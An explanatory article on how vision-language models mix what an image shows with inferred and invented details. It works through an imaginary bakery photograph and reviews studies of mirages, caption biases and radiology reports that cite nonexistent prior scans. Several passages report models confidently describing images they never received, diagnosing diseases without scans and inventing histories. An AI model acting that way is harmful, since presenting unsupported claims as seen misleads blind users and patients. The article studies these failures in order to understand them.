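# Separating what an image shows from what a model infers or invents about it

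## What a picture shows, what can be inferred from it, and what is made up

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all do this, and people use them to read menus and labels, get descriptions of things they cannot see, and ask about old photographs. The answers often mix what an image shows with things the model has added, and the two look alike in the text. An imaginary photograph makes the difference easier to see.

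It is an old black-and-white print. A woman and two children stand before a shop. Above them runs a sign whose beginning lies outside the frame, so that the legible part reads "...SON AND SON, BAKERS". The woman has a dark band around one sleeve. Nobody has written anything on the back. Someone uploads a scan, asks what the picture is about, and gets this:

> This 1918 photograph shows a war widow and her two children outside the family bakery. She wears a mourning band for her husband, who fell in France that spring. She ran the shop alone until her son was old enough to take over.

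The picture shows the woman, the two children, the shop front and the letters on the sign. A statement that any of these is in the picture is *visible*, meaning that a second person could check it by looking at the image alone.

The image shows a dark band on a sleeve. To conclude that it is a mourning band, a viewer has to know that people in many places have worn a black band on the arm after a death. The statement is *inferred*, which means that a viewer reaches it from something visible by a reasoning step that could be wrong. Here it could be wrong because armbands have also marked rank or office, sleeve garters kept long sleeves from dropping over the hands, and a red band can look as dark as a black one in a black-and-white print. The claim that the children are hers is also inferred, from three people standing close together.

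Nothing in the print narrows the date to 1918. Clothes and lettering might support a range of a few decades, and a viewer who gave that range and pointed to the clothes would be inferring. Nothing in the print indicates that the woman had a husband in France or spent years running the shop, and nobody told the model about either. These statements are *invented*, meaning that they are about the image but rest on neither the image nor any named source. The word describes where a claim comes from and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

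Suppose the back of the print did carry a pencilled note, "Mrs Dawson, 1921", or the user had mentioned a great-grandmother. If the model repeated either detail, the statement would be *supplied*, because it comes from a source outside the image. Supplied statements can also be wrong, since families misremember and cataloguers guess, but the reader knows which source to check.

An honest description gives the date as unknown instead of inventing one. A description that labels the origin of each statement therefore uses the label "unknown" where the passage above has an invented detail.

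The bakery history is persuasive partly because its invented details make each other seem plausible. If the year is 1918, a woman in mourning is plausibly a war widow, which in turn makes 1918 a plausible year. The only evidence in the picture for either detail is a strip of dark cloth.

### Where the borders are hard to draw

"Bakery" is an inference from a sign on which the letters B-A-K-E-R-S are visible. It is a short step from there to the shop selling bread on the day of the photograph, and a good one, but it would be wrong if the sign belonged to the house next door or to a tenant who had left. "The *family* bakery" goes further because it ties this woman to the firm, when the print shows only that she stood in front of the shop. Even "a woman" involves a quick judgement from hair and dress, but it counts as visible because people who look at the picture would normally agree on it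 without further information.

Chains of inference are more error-prone than single steps. Inferring "war widow" from the band requires assuming that the band means mourning, that she mourns a husband, and that he died in a war. No single step seems reckless, but with made-up odds of seven in ten, one in two, and one in three, the whole chain holds only about 12% of the time.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 answers to questions about images, in which human annotators marked the passages that the image did not support. Five vision-language models produced most of the answers, and people wrote the rest with deliberate mistakes. When writing the annotation rules, the researchers had to decide whether an answer may draw on outside knowledge, and how to treat a claim that one annotator can infer and another cannot. For example, someone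 who grew up with mourning bands will recognise one that another person takes for trimming. Under the strict rule they chose, a factual claim that annotators cannot verify from the image counts as a hallucination, but an expression of uncertainty such as "it looks like" does not.

The rule is workable but blunt. "She wears a mourning band" and "her husband fell in France" get the same mark, though only the first is based on something visible. Taken literally, the rule would also allow "it looks like her husband fell in France", but a hedge alone doesn't turn an invention into an inference. An inference must start from something in the picture and follow a step that somebody else can check.

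In one example that Mickus and colleagues published in August 2026, a model made a sensible inference from an animal's posture to its activity, but the annotators judged that the animal wasn't in the picture. The question, in French, was what the black sheep in the picture was doing. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small open model, answered that it was grazing and cited its visibly lowered head as evidence. All three annotators marked the words "black sheep" as invention, the label for things not present in the image. They disagreed about how much of the answer to mark. One marked all of it, another two stretches, and the third four shorter ones.

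### What the model does with the picture

Commercial developers mostly don't publish their designs, but many models share the basic design of LLaVA, an open model from 2023. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, 256 of them in LLaVA's first version, and turns each square into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A second component converts those lists into the form a language model uses for tokens, which are pieces of words. The program puts these image tokens before the tokens of the user's question and feeds the whole sequence to a language model. That model computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. With 256 squares, the band on the woman's sleeve might take up only one. Later models accept larger pictures and cut them more finely.

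A model learns the probabilities of the next token during training. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the testing and risks of the company's first widely available model with image input, describes two stages of training. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents, from a large body of text and images. OpenAI then adjusted it to produce outputs that human trainers preferred.

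The finished text doesn't show where each word came from. "Shop" may depend heavily on the image tokens, while "1918" may depend almost entirely on what people tend to write about old photographs, but the model produces both through the same calculation and states them in the same tone. A model can even describe a picture it never received, a failure called a mirage.

Made-up details do most of their harm to people who cannot see the image for themselves. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, tested GPT-4V with its users during 2023. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for 25,000 descriptions on an average day. OpenAI reported one tester's complaint that the model had very confidently described a menu item that was not on the menu. A sighted diner would have caught that error at a glance, but even sighted people cannot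 catch an error in a claim like "fell in France that spring" that way.

### Hallucination, support and truth

The missing menu item is usually called a *hallucination*, which means output that the input does not support but that is presented as if it did. Researchers also use the word for output that is false about the world, and output can fit one meaning without fitting the other. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of how well models summarise text, gives an example. If a passage states that water has a smell and the model writes that water is odourless, the model has written something true but has still hallucinated, because its job was to report the passage. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) named the two standards *faithfulness* to the source and *factuality* with respect to the world, and both names are still in use.

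The gap is wide with photographs because they capture so little of the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the case where a model describes an image correctly but adds information that contradicts what is known about the world or that nobody can verify. The bakery history is an example, since the model correctly described what was in front of the camera before adding it.

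Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. They worked on written questions with short reference answers, not on images, but the definitions carry over. Let $R$ be the reference and $c$ a claim in the model's answer. By the standard of faithfulness, the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim for which

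$$R \not\models c$$

that is, any claim that the reference does not establish. By the standard of factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim for which

$$R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c))$$

Under factual correctness, a claim is a hallucination if the reference contradicts it, or if it is specific enough to check and turns out to be false. A correct answer with a true extra detail passes this test but counts as a hallucination under faithfulness.

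If $R$ is the photograph, it contradicts "the woman is alone" but merely fails to support "1918". If a diary turns up next year and proves that the year was 1918, the date will be true but still invented, because the photograph doesn't support it. A statement can also be correctly labeled as inferred and still be false. For example, a careful viewer might reason from the band that the woman is "probably" in mourning, and the diary might then reveal that she wore sleeve garters to keep her cuffs out of the flour.

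The labels therefore record whether the photograph supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The photograph's owner no doubt wants the truth, but often nobody can provide it. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources when the reference answer did not settle a claim, but there may be no such source for an anonymous print with a blank back. Anyone holding the print can still examine whether it supports a claim.

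A checker who does not choose between the two standards will get muddled results. In the same study, one annotator labelled 900 answers from three small open models for factual correctness, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of seven language models acting as judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed better with the human when it was prompted to assess factual correctness rather than support from the reference, and false alarms made up a smaller share of the error. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is still often the intended target when the task is to report given evidence. Describing a photograph is such a task.

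*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for text models, draws the line differently, defining hallucination by consistency with the user's input and with the model's training data. This definition works poorly for photographs. Training data surely contain a great deal about war widows in 1918, so the bakery history is consistent with them, but as far as anyone can tell from an unidentified print, they contain nothing about this woman. A viewer can use general knowledge to infer mourning from the band, but not to establish a particular fact about a stranger.

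### "Ungrounded inference"

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4V system card defines *ungrounded inferences* as "inferences that are not justified by the information the user has provided", which for this model means information in the image or the text. Its examples are answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person, questions that the picture alone typically cannot settle. A fact supplied in the user's text counts as grounded. An ungrounded inference is thus roughly an invented statement, although the word "inference" implies that it was drawn from some evidence.

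Outside experts whom OpenAI invited to test early versions found that they could often elicit such statements by making the model choose between options and then explain its choice. The explanations frequently contained stereotypes. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on body weight.

OpenAI addressed this problem by further training GPT-4V to refuse requests for ungrounded inference about people, an approach it called conservative. The model then refused 100% of such requests in the company's internal tests. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the definition of ungrounded inference for its models o3 and o4-mini, with scores of 0.99 and 0.95 on ordinary requests and 0.92 and 0.81 on adversarial ones. A year later, the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported only tests for disallowed content. All these figures come from the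 developer, and they measure how reliably a model refuses to make ungrounded inferences about people. They don't measure how often it adds unsupported details, such as a year or a marriage, when answering a harmless question.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) separates traits that a voice recording cannot reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence, from traits that it plausibly can, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about intelligence and to hedge its answers about accent: "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." This answer cites its evidence and leaves room for error, as a good inference from a photograph would. The share of correct responses across both kinds of question rose from 0.60 in an early version of the model to 0.84 in the released one.

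Refusal is a poor response to the bakery photograph, though it may be the right one to "who is more dangerous?" The person who uploaded the photograph would like the model to point out the band on the sleeve and explain what such bands commonly meant, and a model that declined the whole question would do neither.

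## Why a model fills in what the picture does not tell

Researchers can find out how much of a description comes from the model by asking about a picture without sending one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that included X-rays, licence plates, birds and paintings. They sent each question as text alone, without mentioning that the picture was missing. For example, they asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

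GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. The researchers then added an instruction of a type common in model testing: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With this instruction, most models confidently described visual details 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence to use, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

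The answers were specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited its branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed a handwritten note as a reminder about the expiry date of milk, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd.

The invented medical findings were skewed towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a description and diagnosis of each of five kinds of medical image, again without sending any images. "Normal" was among the most frequent single answers, but more answers named a disease, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Part of this skew may come from the prompt, in which the researchers said there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis".

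The headline rates are probably somewhat too high. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and counted a response as a mirage whenever GPT-5 found neither a mention of the missing image nor any sign of doubt. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) later gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels. It caught 96% of the real mirages, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. Their material included wrong images as well as blank ones, so the error in the headline rates may differ in size. Asadi and colleagues also saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the APIs they used for testing, though mentioning an attachment in the prompt removed most of the difference.

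Models can often answer questions about a picture without seeing it because the wording contains clues to the answer. Across six standard tests of image understanding, four models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. Lucky guesses explain some of that accuracy. But on MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images where random guessing would score 20%, GPT-5.1 got 44% of the questions right without the images and 61.5% with them. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test, and it outscored radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average.

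### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three multiple-choice tests without images, using two versions of the prompt. One referred to an image without saying it was missing. The other added that the image was missing and asked the model to "take your best guess". The model was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects when it wasn't told the image was missing, better in 5 when it was told to guess, and equally well in 2.

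Asadi and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has two modes. They suggest that when it treats its answer as a guess, it responds more conservatively, using only what the question openly contains, but when it proceeds as though it had an image, it also uses hidden patterns in how the test's questions and answers fit together. They call this account inferential, and they did not look inside the model.

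The comparison shows that adding a sentence about the missing image changes the model's answers, but not that the model invents less. Both prompts required the model to choose exactly one option, so it couldn't leave a question open, and the researchers counted correct choices, not unsupported details. GPT-5.1 might have made up just as many findings in the second condition and only picked the wrong letter more often. The added text also asked for a written reason, which may itself have affected accuracy, and only one model took the tests both ways.

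### What the training objective rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In the usual setup, the model receives an image and a question, and training adjusts it to make a reference answer more probable. The quantity that training tries to minimise is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right]$$

$V$ is the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the reference answer. $D$ is the distribution the training examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over it. The model's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)$ is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. The loss is low when that probability is high.

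In the data, $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows only the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is what remains for someone who also sees the image. The difference is the conditional mutual information $I(A;V \mid Q)$, which measures how much seeing the image reduces the uncertainty.

Let $\theta^\star$ be the best possible model and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ the best model that ignores the image, in the sense that its answer probabilities stay the same whatever the image is. The first proposition says that

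$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^\star) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

A model's loss is lowest when it reproduces the true answer frequencies given the inputs it uses. This minimum is $H(A \mid Q, V)$ for a model that predicts the answer $A$ from both the question $Q$ and the image $V$, and $H(A \mid Q)$ for one that ignores the image. If the image adds little information about the answer beyond what the question provides, the two losses are nearly equal, so training barely favors the model that uses the image.

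Take the question "When was this taken?" and some invented numbers. Suppose that training contains only two answers to it, "the 1910s" for 70% of the photographs and "the 1940s" for 30%. In 35% of the photographs a First World War uniform settles the matter, and in 15% a car from the 1940s does. The other half contain no clue, but each still comes with a date, and in 70% of these cases it is the 1910s. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, the uncertainty without the image is

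$$H(A \mid Q) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88$$

A model that uses the image has no uncertainty about the half with a uniform or a car, and the full 0.88 bits about the rest, so $H(A \mid Q, V) \approx 0.44$. Ignoring the image therefore adds about 0.44 bits of uncertainty per question. For the question "What does the sign say?", if 1,000 different signs are equally likely and all are legible, ignoring the image adds $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, which is more than twenty times as much.

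The example also shows a problem besides ignoring the image. Given a photograph with no clue to its date, even $\theta^\star$ assigns 70% to the 1910s and 30% to the 1940s, because those are the frequencies in the answers it learned from. It doesn't answer "unknown" because no training example did. If the program always picks the most likely answer, it will date every such photograph to the 1910s. The bakery print is one of these photographs, so looking at it more carefully would not reveal the year.

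Ahmed and colleagues asked five commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 4,751 questions with and without the images. Seeing the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 percentage point on a set of medical exam questions to 77 points on scanned documents. Without images, the models explicitly declined to answer 43% of the document questions on average, but only 3% of the medical ones. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn to rely on the image when the answer depends on it. However, the medical questions were multiple choice and the document questions mostly weren't. Among questions of the same format, the relation between accuracy gain and how often models declined largely disappeared, except in a small group of yes/no questions. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that accuracy gains don't estimate $I(A;V \mid Q)$, the information the image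 provides about the answer once the question is known.

The proposition proves that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores the image. Ahmed and colleagues say it doesn't prove that training will produce such a model, but they suspect that training tends to, because the language part has already been trained extensively on text. It can predict many answers from the start, which leaves little error for the vision part to learn from.

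### Filling the gap with a likely picture

The second proposition concerns inputs that training never contains. In the idealised data set $D$, every question comes with a relevant image. The loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is absent, written $v = \varnothing$, or unrelated to the question. Two models that behave identically on $D$ would have equal losses even if, when the image is missing, one declines to answer and the other invents an answer.

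This much follows from the definition of the loss. What comes next is a supposition, and Ahmed and colleagues introduce it with the word "Suppose". They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely. For a finite set of possible images, that average is a weighted sum:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_{v} \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$$

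The lowercase letters $a$, $q$ and $v$ are a particular answer, question and image. The model has learned to give image $v$ the weight $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ when it reads question $q$, and the sum uses these weights to average the model's answers over all images. If most of the weight lies on images similar to the most likely one, $v^\star$, the average is close to $p_\theta(a \mid q, v^\star)$, and the model answers as though it were looking at $v^\star$. Statisticians call this kind of filling in *imputation*.

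The numbers from the dating example can go straight into the formula. Give photographs with a uniform a weight of 0.35, those with a car 0.15, and those without a clue 0.50. The probability of "the 1910s" with no image is then

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.50 \times 0.7 = 0.70$$

This equals the share of "the 1910s" among the training answers, because averaging over images in their true proportions always gives the frequencies that a text-only model would use. Answer frequencies alone therefore can't show whether a model has imputed a picture or relied only on the words.

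The two accounts differ if the imputed pictures are unusual. Ahmed and colleagues argue that they will be, since people tend to share and ask about images that have something to notice in them. Suppose the weights are 0.80 for uniforms, 0.05 for cars and 0.15 for photographs without a clue. The probability of "the 1910s" then rises to 0.905, and the model also has a uniform to describe. Such a skew would also explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported so many diseases in scans that nobody had sent.

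When Ahmed and colleagues further trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid pairs of images and questions, the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as valid rose from 0.447 to 0.964. This result fits the proposition but doesn't establish imputation, since a model that had learned to answer from the words would do the same.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages, answers that don't rely on the picture, come in two kinds. The model either answers from the text alone or builds a "spurious image", meaning internal activity that represents something not in the picture. The researchers tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They rephrased questions slightly until the same model, with the same image, gave one answer that seemed to rely on the picture and one that didn't. They judged this by whether the answer stayed nearly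 the same when they removed the image. A simple classifier that compared the model's internal activity for the two answers correctly identified which was which 71 to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the test. It did best on radiology questions whose wording offers few clues to the answer, which is where one would expect spurious images if they exist. However, activity that predicts a mirage need not represent an image, and the researchers call the two kinds a hypothesis.

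### When the model has seen the evidence

Most people do attach the picture, but a model can recognise the relevant evidence in it and still answer from the text. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph and a caption with a blank, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text alone suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the men are playing volleyball and the women are playing soccer.

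The researchers selected cases in which a model kept a wrong guess, made from text alone, after receiving the image. They then asked it simple questions about what the image showed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, recognized that the correct thing was in the image in 92.9% of these cases. It linked the right people to the right activity in 87.5%, but rejected false alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16.1%. When the image had corrected the guess, it rejected them 59.8% of the time. Three other models showed the same pattern, always with the largest gap in rejecting the false alternative. So a model may correctly report a dark band on a sleeve and still assume the most likely explanation for it.

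### Why longer answers drift from the picture

In 2024, Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured how much the image matters at each point of an answer. At every token they computed the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the image and once without it. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ with the image and $r_i$ without it, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is

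$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{r_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the image makes no difference and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. As LLaVA's descriptions of everyday photographs grew longer, the distance shrank and the descriptions mentioned more objects that weren't in the photograph. Favero and colleagues called this effect conditioning dilution.

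A small distance is not always a bad sign. After "peanut but", any model will write "ter" with or without a picture. The image may also have already influenced an earlier word. Once a model has written "kitchen", for example, it relies less on the image to predict "oven".

Later studies also find this decline, though some of them concern old models. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the image's influence fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA's captions to 0.07 in the second, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for another model, Shikra. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) adds that the influence is always uneven, with the image strongly changing the prediction at only a few tokens.

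Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, examined eight newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families while they reasoned through test questions. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, was strongest on the image within the first few tens of tokens, then shifted increasingly to the models' own text. To check this, the researchers deleted all the image tokens partway through the answers, which removed up to 59% of the tokens in the original prompt with only a very small drop in accuracy.

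How reassuring that last result is depends on what the rest of the answer requires. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's access to the image at different points while it counted coloured shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost accuracy if they blocked access before it had written down the colours the question required, but much less if they did so afterwards. A model that writes down the important details early can work from that text, but it can't recover a detail it left out once the image is blocked.

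Length itself may not cause the extra inventions. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested three older models, including LLaVA 1.5, on 500 photographs. When they cropped each picture to about its central third, the models invented objects earlier in their descriptions. The same happened when they left the picture whole, put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. The more description they supplied, the earlier the inventions came.

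According to Zheng and colleagues, this happens because the text has to stay consistent with what came before without repeating it, and also has to seem complete. When the model can't recognise anything more, it adds things that would fit. The inventions were also fairly stable across prompts. The researchers used five different prompts for each photograph, and objects that appeared under only one made up about 30% of the total. A user who rewords the question and gets the same detail has therefore learned little about whether it is in the picture.

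These experiments counted objects in captions and correct answers on tests, not invented histories. If the same pressures apply, a history should be close to the worst case. A plain print offers few things to name and the user has asked for a full account, so the model soon runs out of things it can recognise. It can't have noted the year or the husband's fate earlier, because neither is in the picture. Once it has written "This 1918 photograph shows a war widow", a husband who fell in France is a likely continuation with or without the print.

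## How captions and reports teach models to add a history

Much of the text that vision-language models learn from is captions and reports that people wrote about pictures. The writers often included details the picture doesn't show, which they had either guessed or known from another source. In training, whatever they wrote counts as the right answer, so a model is rewarded for adding the same sort of detail.

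### Guesses in photo captions

Flickr30K, a collection often used to train captioning models, has over 30,000 photographs with five captions each. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, wrote the captions without any information about the circumstances of the photographs. The researchers who gathered the first part of the collection therefore assumed that the captions contained only what the images show. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) found many captions that don't fit this assumption.

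One photograph shows a blond girl and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and looking at each other. The first caption describes only that. The second describes a boss scolding a worker, the third a manager talking to an employee about job performance, and the fourth a boss criticising the girl. The fifth describes employees of a company called Sonic talking about work.

van Miltenburg calls such additions *unwarranted inferences*, meaning statements that go beyond what the visual data alone can tell us and rest on further assumptions about the world. They fall into six types:

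| Type | What caption writers added |
|---|---|
| Activity | The man facing the girl is giving her a "stern lecture" |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people are African-American, whether or not the photograph comes from the USA |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man is fastening his climbing harness "in order to have some fun" |
| Relation | Older people with children around them are parents, and small children are siblings |
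| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

Some of these are reasonable inferences and others are closer to invention. An adult among children often is a parent, but being in a workshop isn't enough to show that someone is a graphics designer. Van Miltenburg looked through a subset of the captions for examples and didn't count them, so the study doesn't establish how common such additions are.

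Three of the five writers described the man as the girl's superior. Agreement between viewers is normally good evidence that the image shows what they describe, but these three may have agreed because they share a stereotype about who manages whom. A model trained on these captions cannot distinguish agreement based on the image from agreement based on a stereotype.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected over a million captions under rules that should have discouraged adding a history. Crowdworkers were not to describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, describe what a person might say, or give people proper names. They also had to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and use at least eight words.

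These rules ruled out writing that the baker's husband died fighting in France, but they allowed "a widow and her two children outside the family bakery", because no rule forbade guessing who people are or how they are related.

COCO's caption writers sometimes guessed people's gender. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes unwarranted inferences about gender in their captions, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) gives some idea of how common these were. For the second study, researchers labelled photographs as showing women or men from the words in their captions, and three people then checked 200 photographs with each label. By majority vote, 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels were right. Most of the conflicts arose in photographs that left the person's gender vague or hidden, where the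 caption writers tended to rely on context or stereotype. These checks covered only gender, so they don't show how well the writers followed the rule about past and future.

Stricter instructions may not stop crowdworkers from speculating. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020), van Miltenburg argues that they speculate, despite being told not to, because they get a picture without any context. It is hard to describe a picture without interpreting it, and interpreting it often means filling in missing details, much as the imputation account supposes models do.

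Other projects allowed some guessing. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reprints the guidelines for XM3600, a multilingual collection. The guidelines accept reasonable assumptions as long as nothing in the image contradicts them. Their example is calling a mix of adults and children "families".

### Earlier scans that the model never received

It is hard to measure how much guessing a model learns from photo captions, because someone has to check each statement against the picture. Chest X-ray reports offer a cleaner test. Radiologists usually compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and write things like "heart size is unchanged". That statement is supplied, because it relies on a record that the radiologist has and a colleague could look up. A model trained on such reports may write the same sentence after receiving a single scan. The sentence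 is then invented, even if the patient's heart hasn't changed. A reader can tell the supplied statement from the invented one only by finding out what the writer had access to.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* ("priors" are earlier examinations), studied this problem in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. They found that references to earlier scans were variations on 18 keywords, such as "unchanged", "stable", "worse" and "again", and that 76.3% of the reports contained at least one. The share of reports that make a comparison is somewhat lower, because the keyword "change" can also describe what is on the current scan, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

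To remove the references, the researchers edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two methods. In the first, a small language model flagged sentences that mentioned earlier scans, and GPT-3 rewrote them. Flagging saved money, because running GPT-3 on every sentence would have cost an estimated $92,000. The second method, GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove" and deleted those labelled "remove". The researchers compared each method's deletions with the hand-edited versions using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed deletions. GILBERT scored 0.84 and the GPT-3 method 0.56.

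GILBERT reduced the number of keywords in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074. Because it could only delete, it also left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." A more serious problem is that deleting a sentence like "Heart size is stable" leaves a gap that only someone who looks at the scan can fill, because the sentence doesn't indicate whether the heart is enlarged. For the test set, a radiologist and two medical students replaced such sentences by hand with descriptions of the heart's current state where necessary.

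Ramesh and colleagues then retrained an existing system, CXR-RePaiR, on the edited reports. It searches a store of existing reports for the report or sentences that best match the new scan instead of composing text, so any invented comparison in its output was a sentence that a radiologist had written about a different patient.

The retrained system scored slightly better on every measure of similarity to the test reports. Its best score on BERTScore, which compares meaning, was 0.2351, against 0.2292 for the system trained on the original data in the same setting. But the test reports had no references to earlier scans either, so a system that produced fewer such references would match them better even if it interpreted the scans no more accurately. The researchers compared the two systems' invented references only through examples.

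*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured how often a model called RadTex referred to earlier scans it had not seen. A keyword-based program found such references in 43.0% of the model's generated reports. When the researchers removed sentences with these references from the training reports and retrained the model, the hallucinations fell by 99.8%. The same program cleaned the training text and checked the output, so any phrasing it didn't recognise would have stayed in the training text and gone uncounted in the output. Even so, the drop is strong evidence that the model learned to make these references from the training reports. The retrained model also scored 4.0% lower on a measure of how accurately the generated reports identify medical conditions.

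### Training against invented comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, corrected a model that had already learned from MIMIC-CXR, which avoided the expense of cleaning the whole training set and starting again. They had GPT-4 go line by line through reports that contained comparisons. It kept lines without a comparison, rewrote comparisons that also described the current scan ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present"), and dropped lines that made no sense without the earlier scan. This produced 19,806 pairs of reports, each with a preferred edited version and a dispreferred original.

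Direct preference optimization trains a model on such pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the scan with any accompanying text, $y_w$ the preferred report and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a report, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred report more likely and the dispreferred one less likely than the original model did.

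The two reports in a pair are mostly the same, though, and the standard loss also lowers the probability of the correct lines in the dispreferred one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried multiplying the log-probabilities of words in lines unrelated to earlier scans by a weight $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the standard loss, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes those lines from it.

They counted references to earlier scans by searching for 43 word fragments in reports on 1,383 test studies. A radiologist or trainee radiologist also read the reports for 33 of the studies, without knowing which model had written them, and noted errors serious enough to affect a patient's care.

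| Model | Lines per report citing an earlier scan | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference training, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference training, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference training, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

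All three kinds of preference training reduced invented comparisons, but the version that removed the most also made major errors in the most reports, about 28 of the 33, compared with 21 for the original model. Its automatic accuracy score on the full test set also dropped significantly. The other two versions stayed close to the original, which wasn't very accurate.

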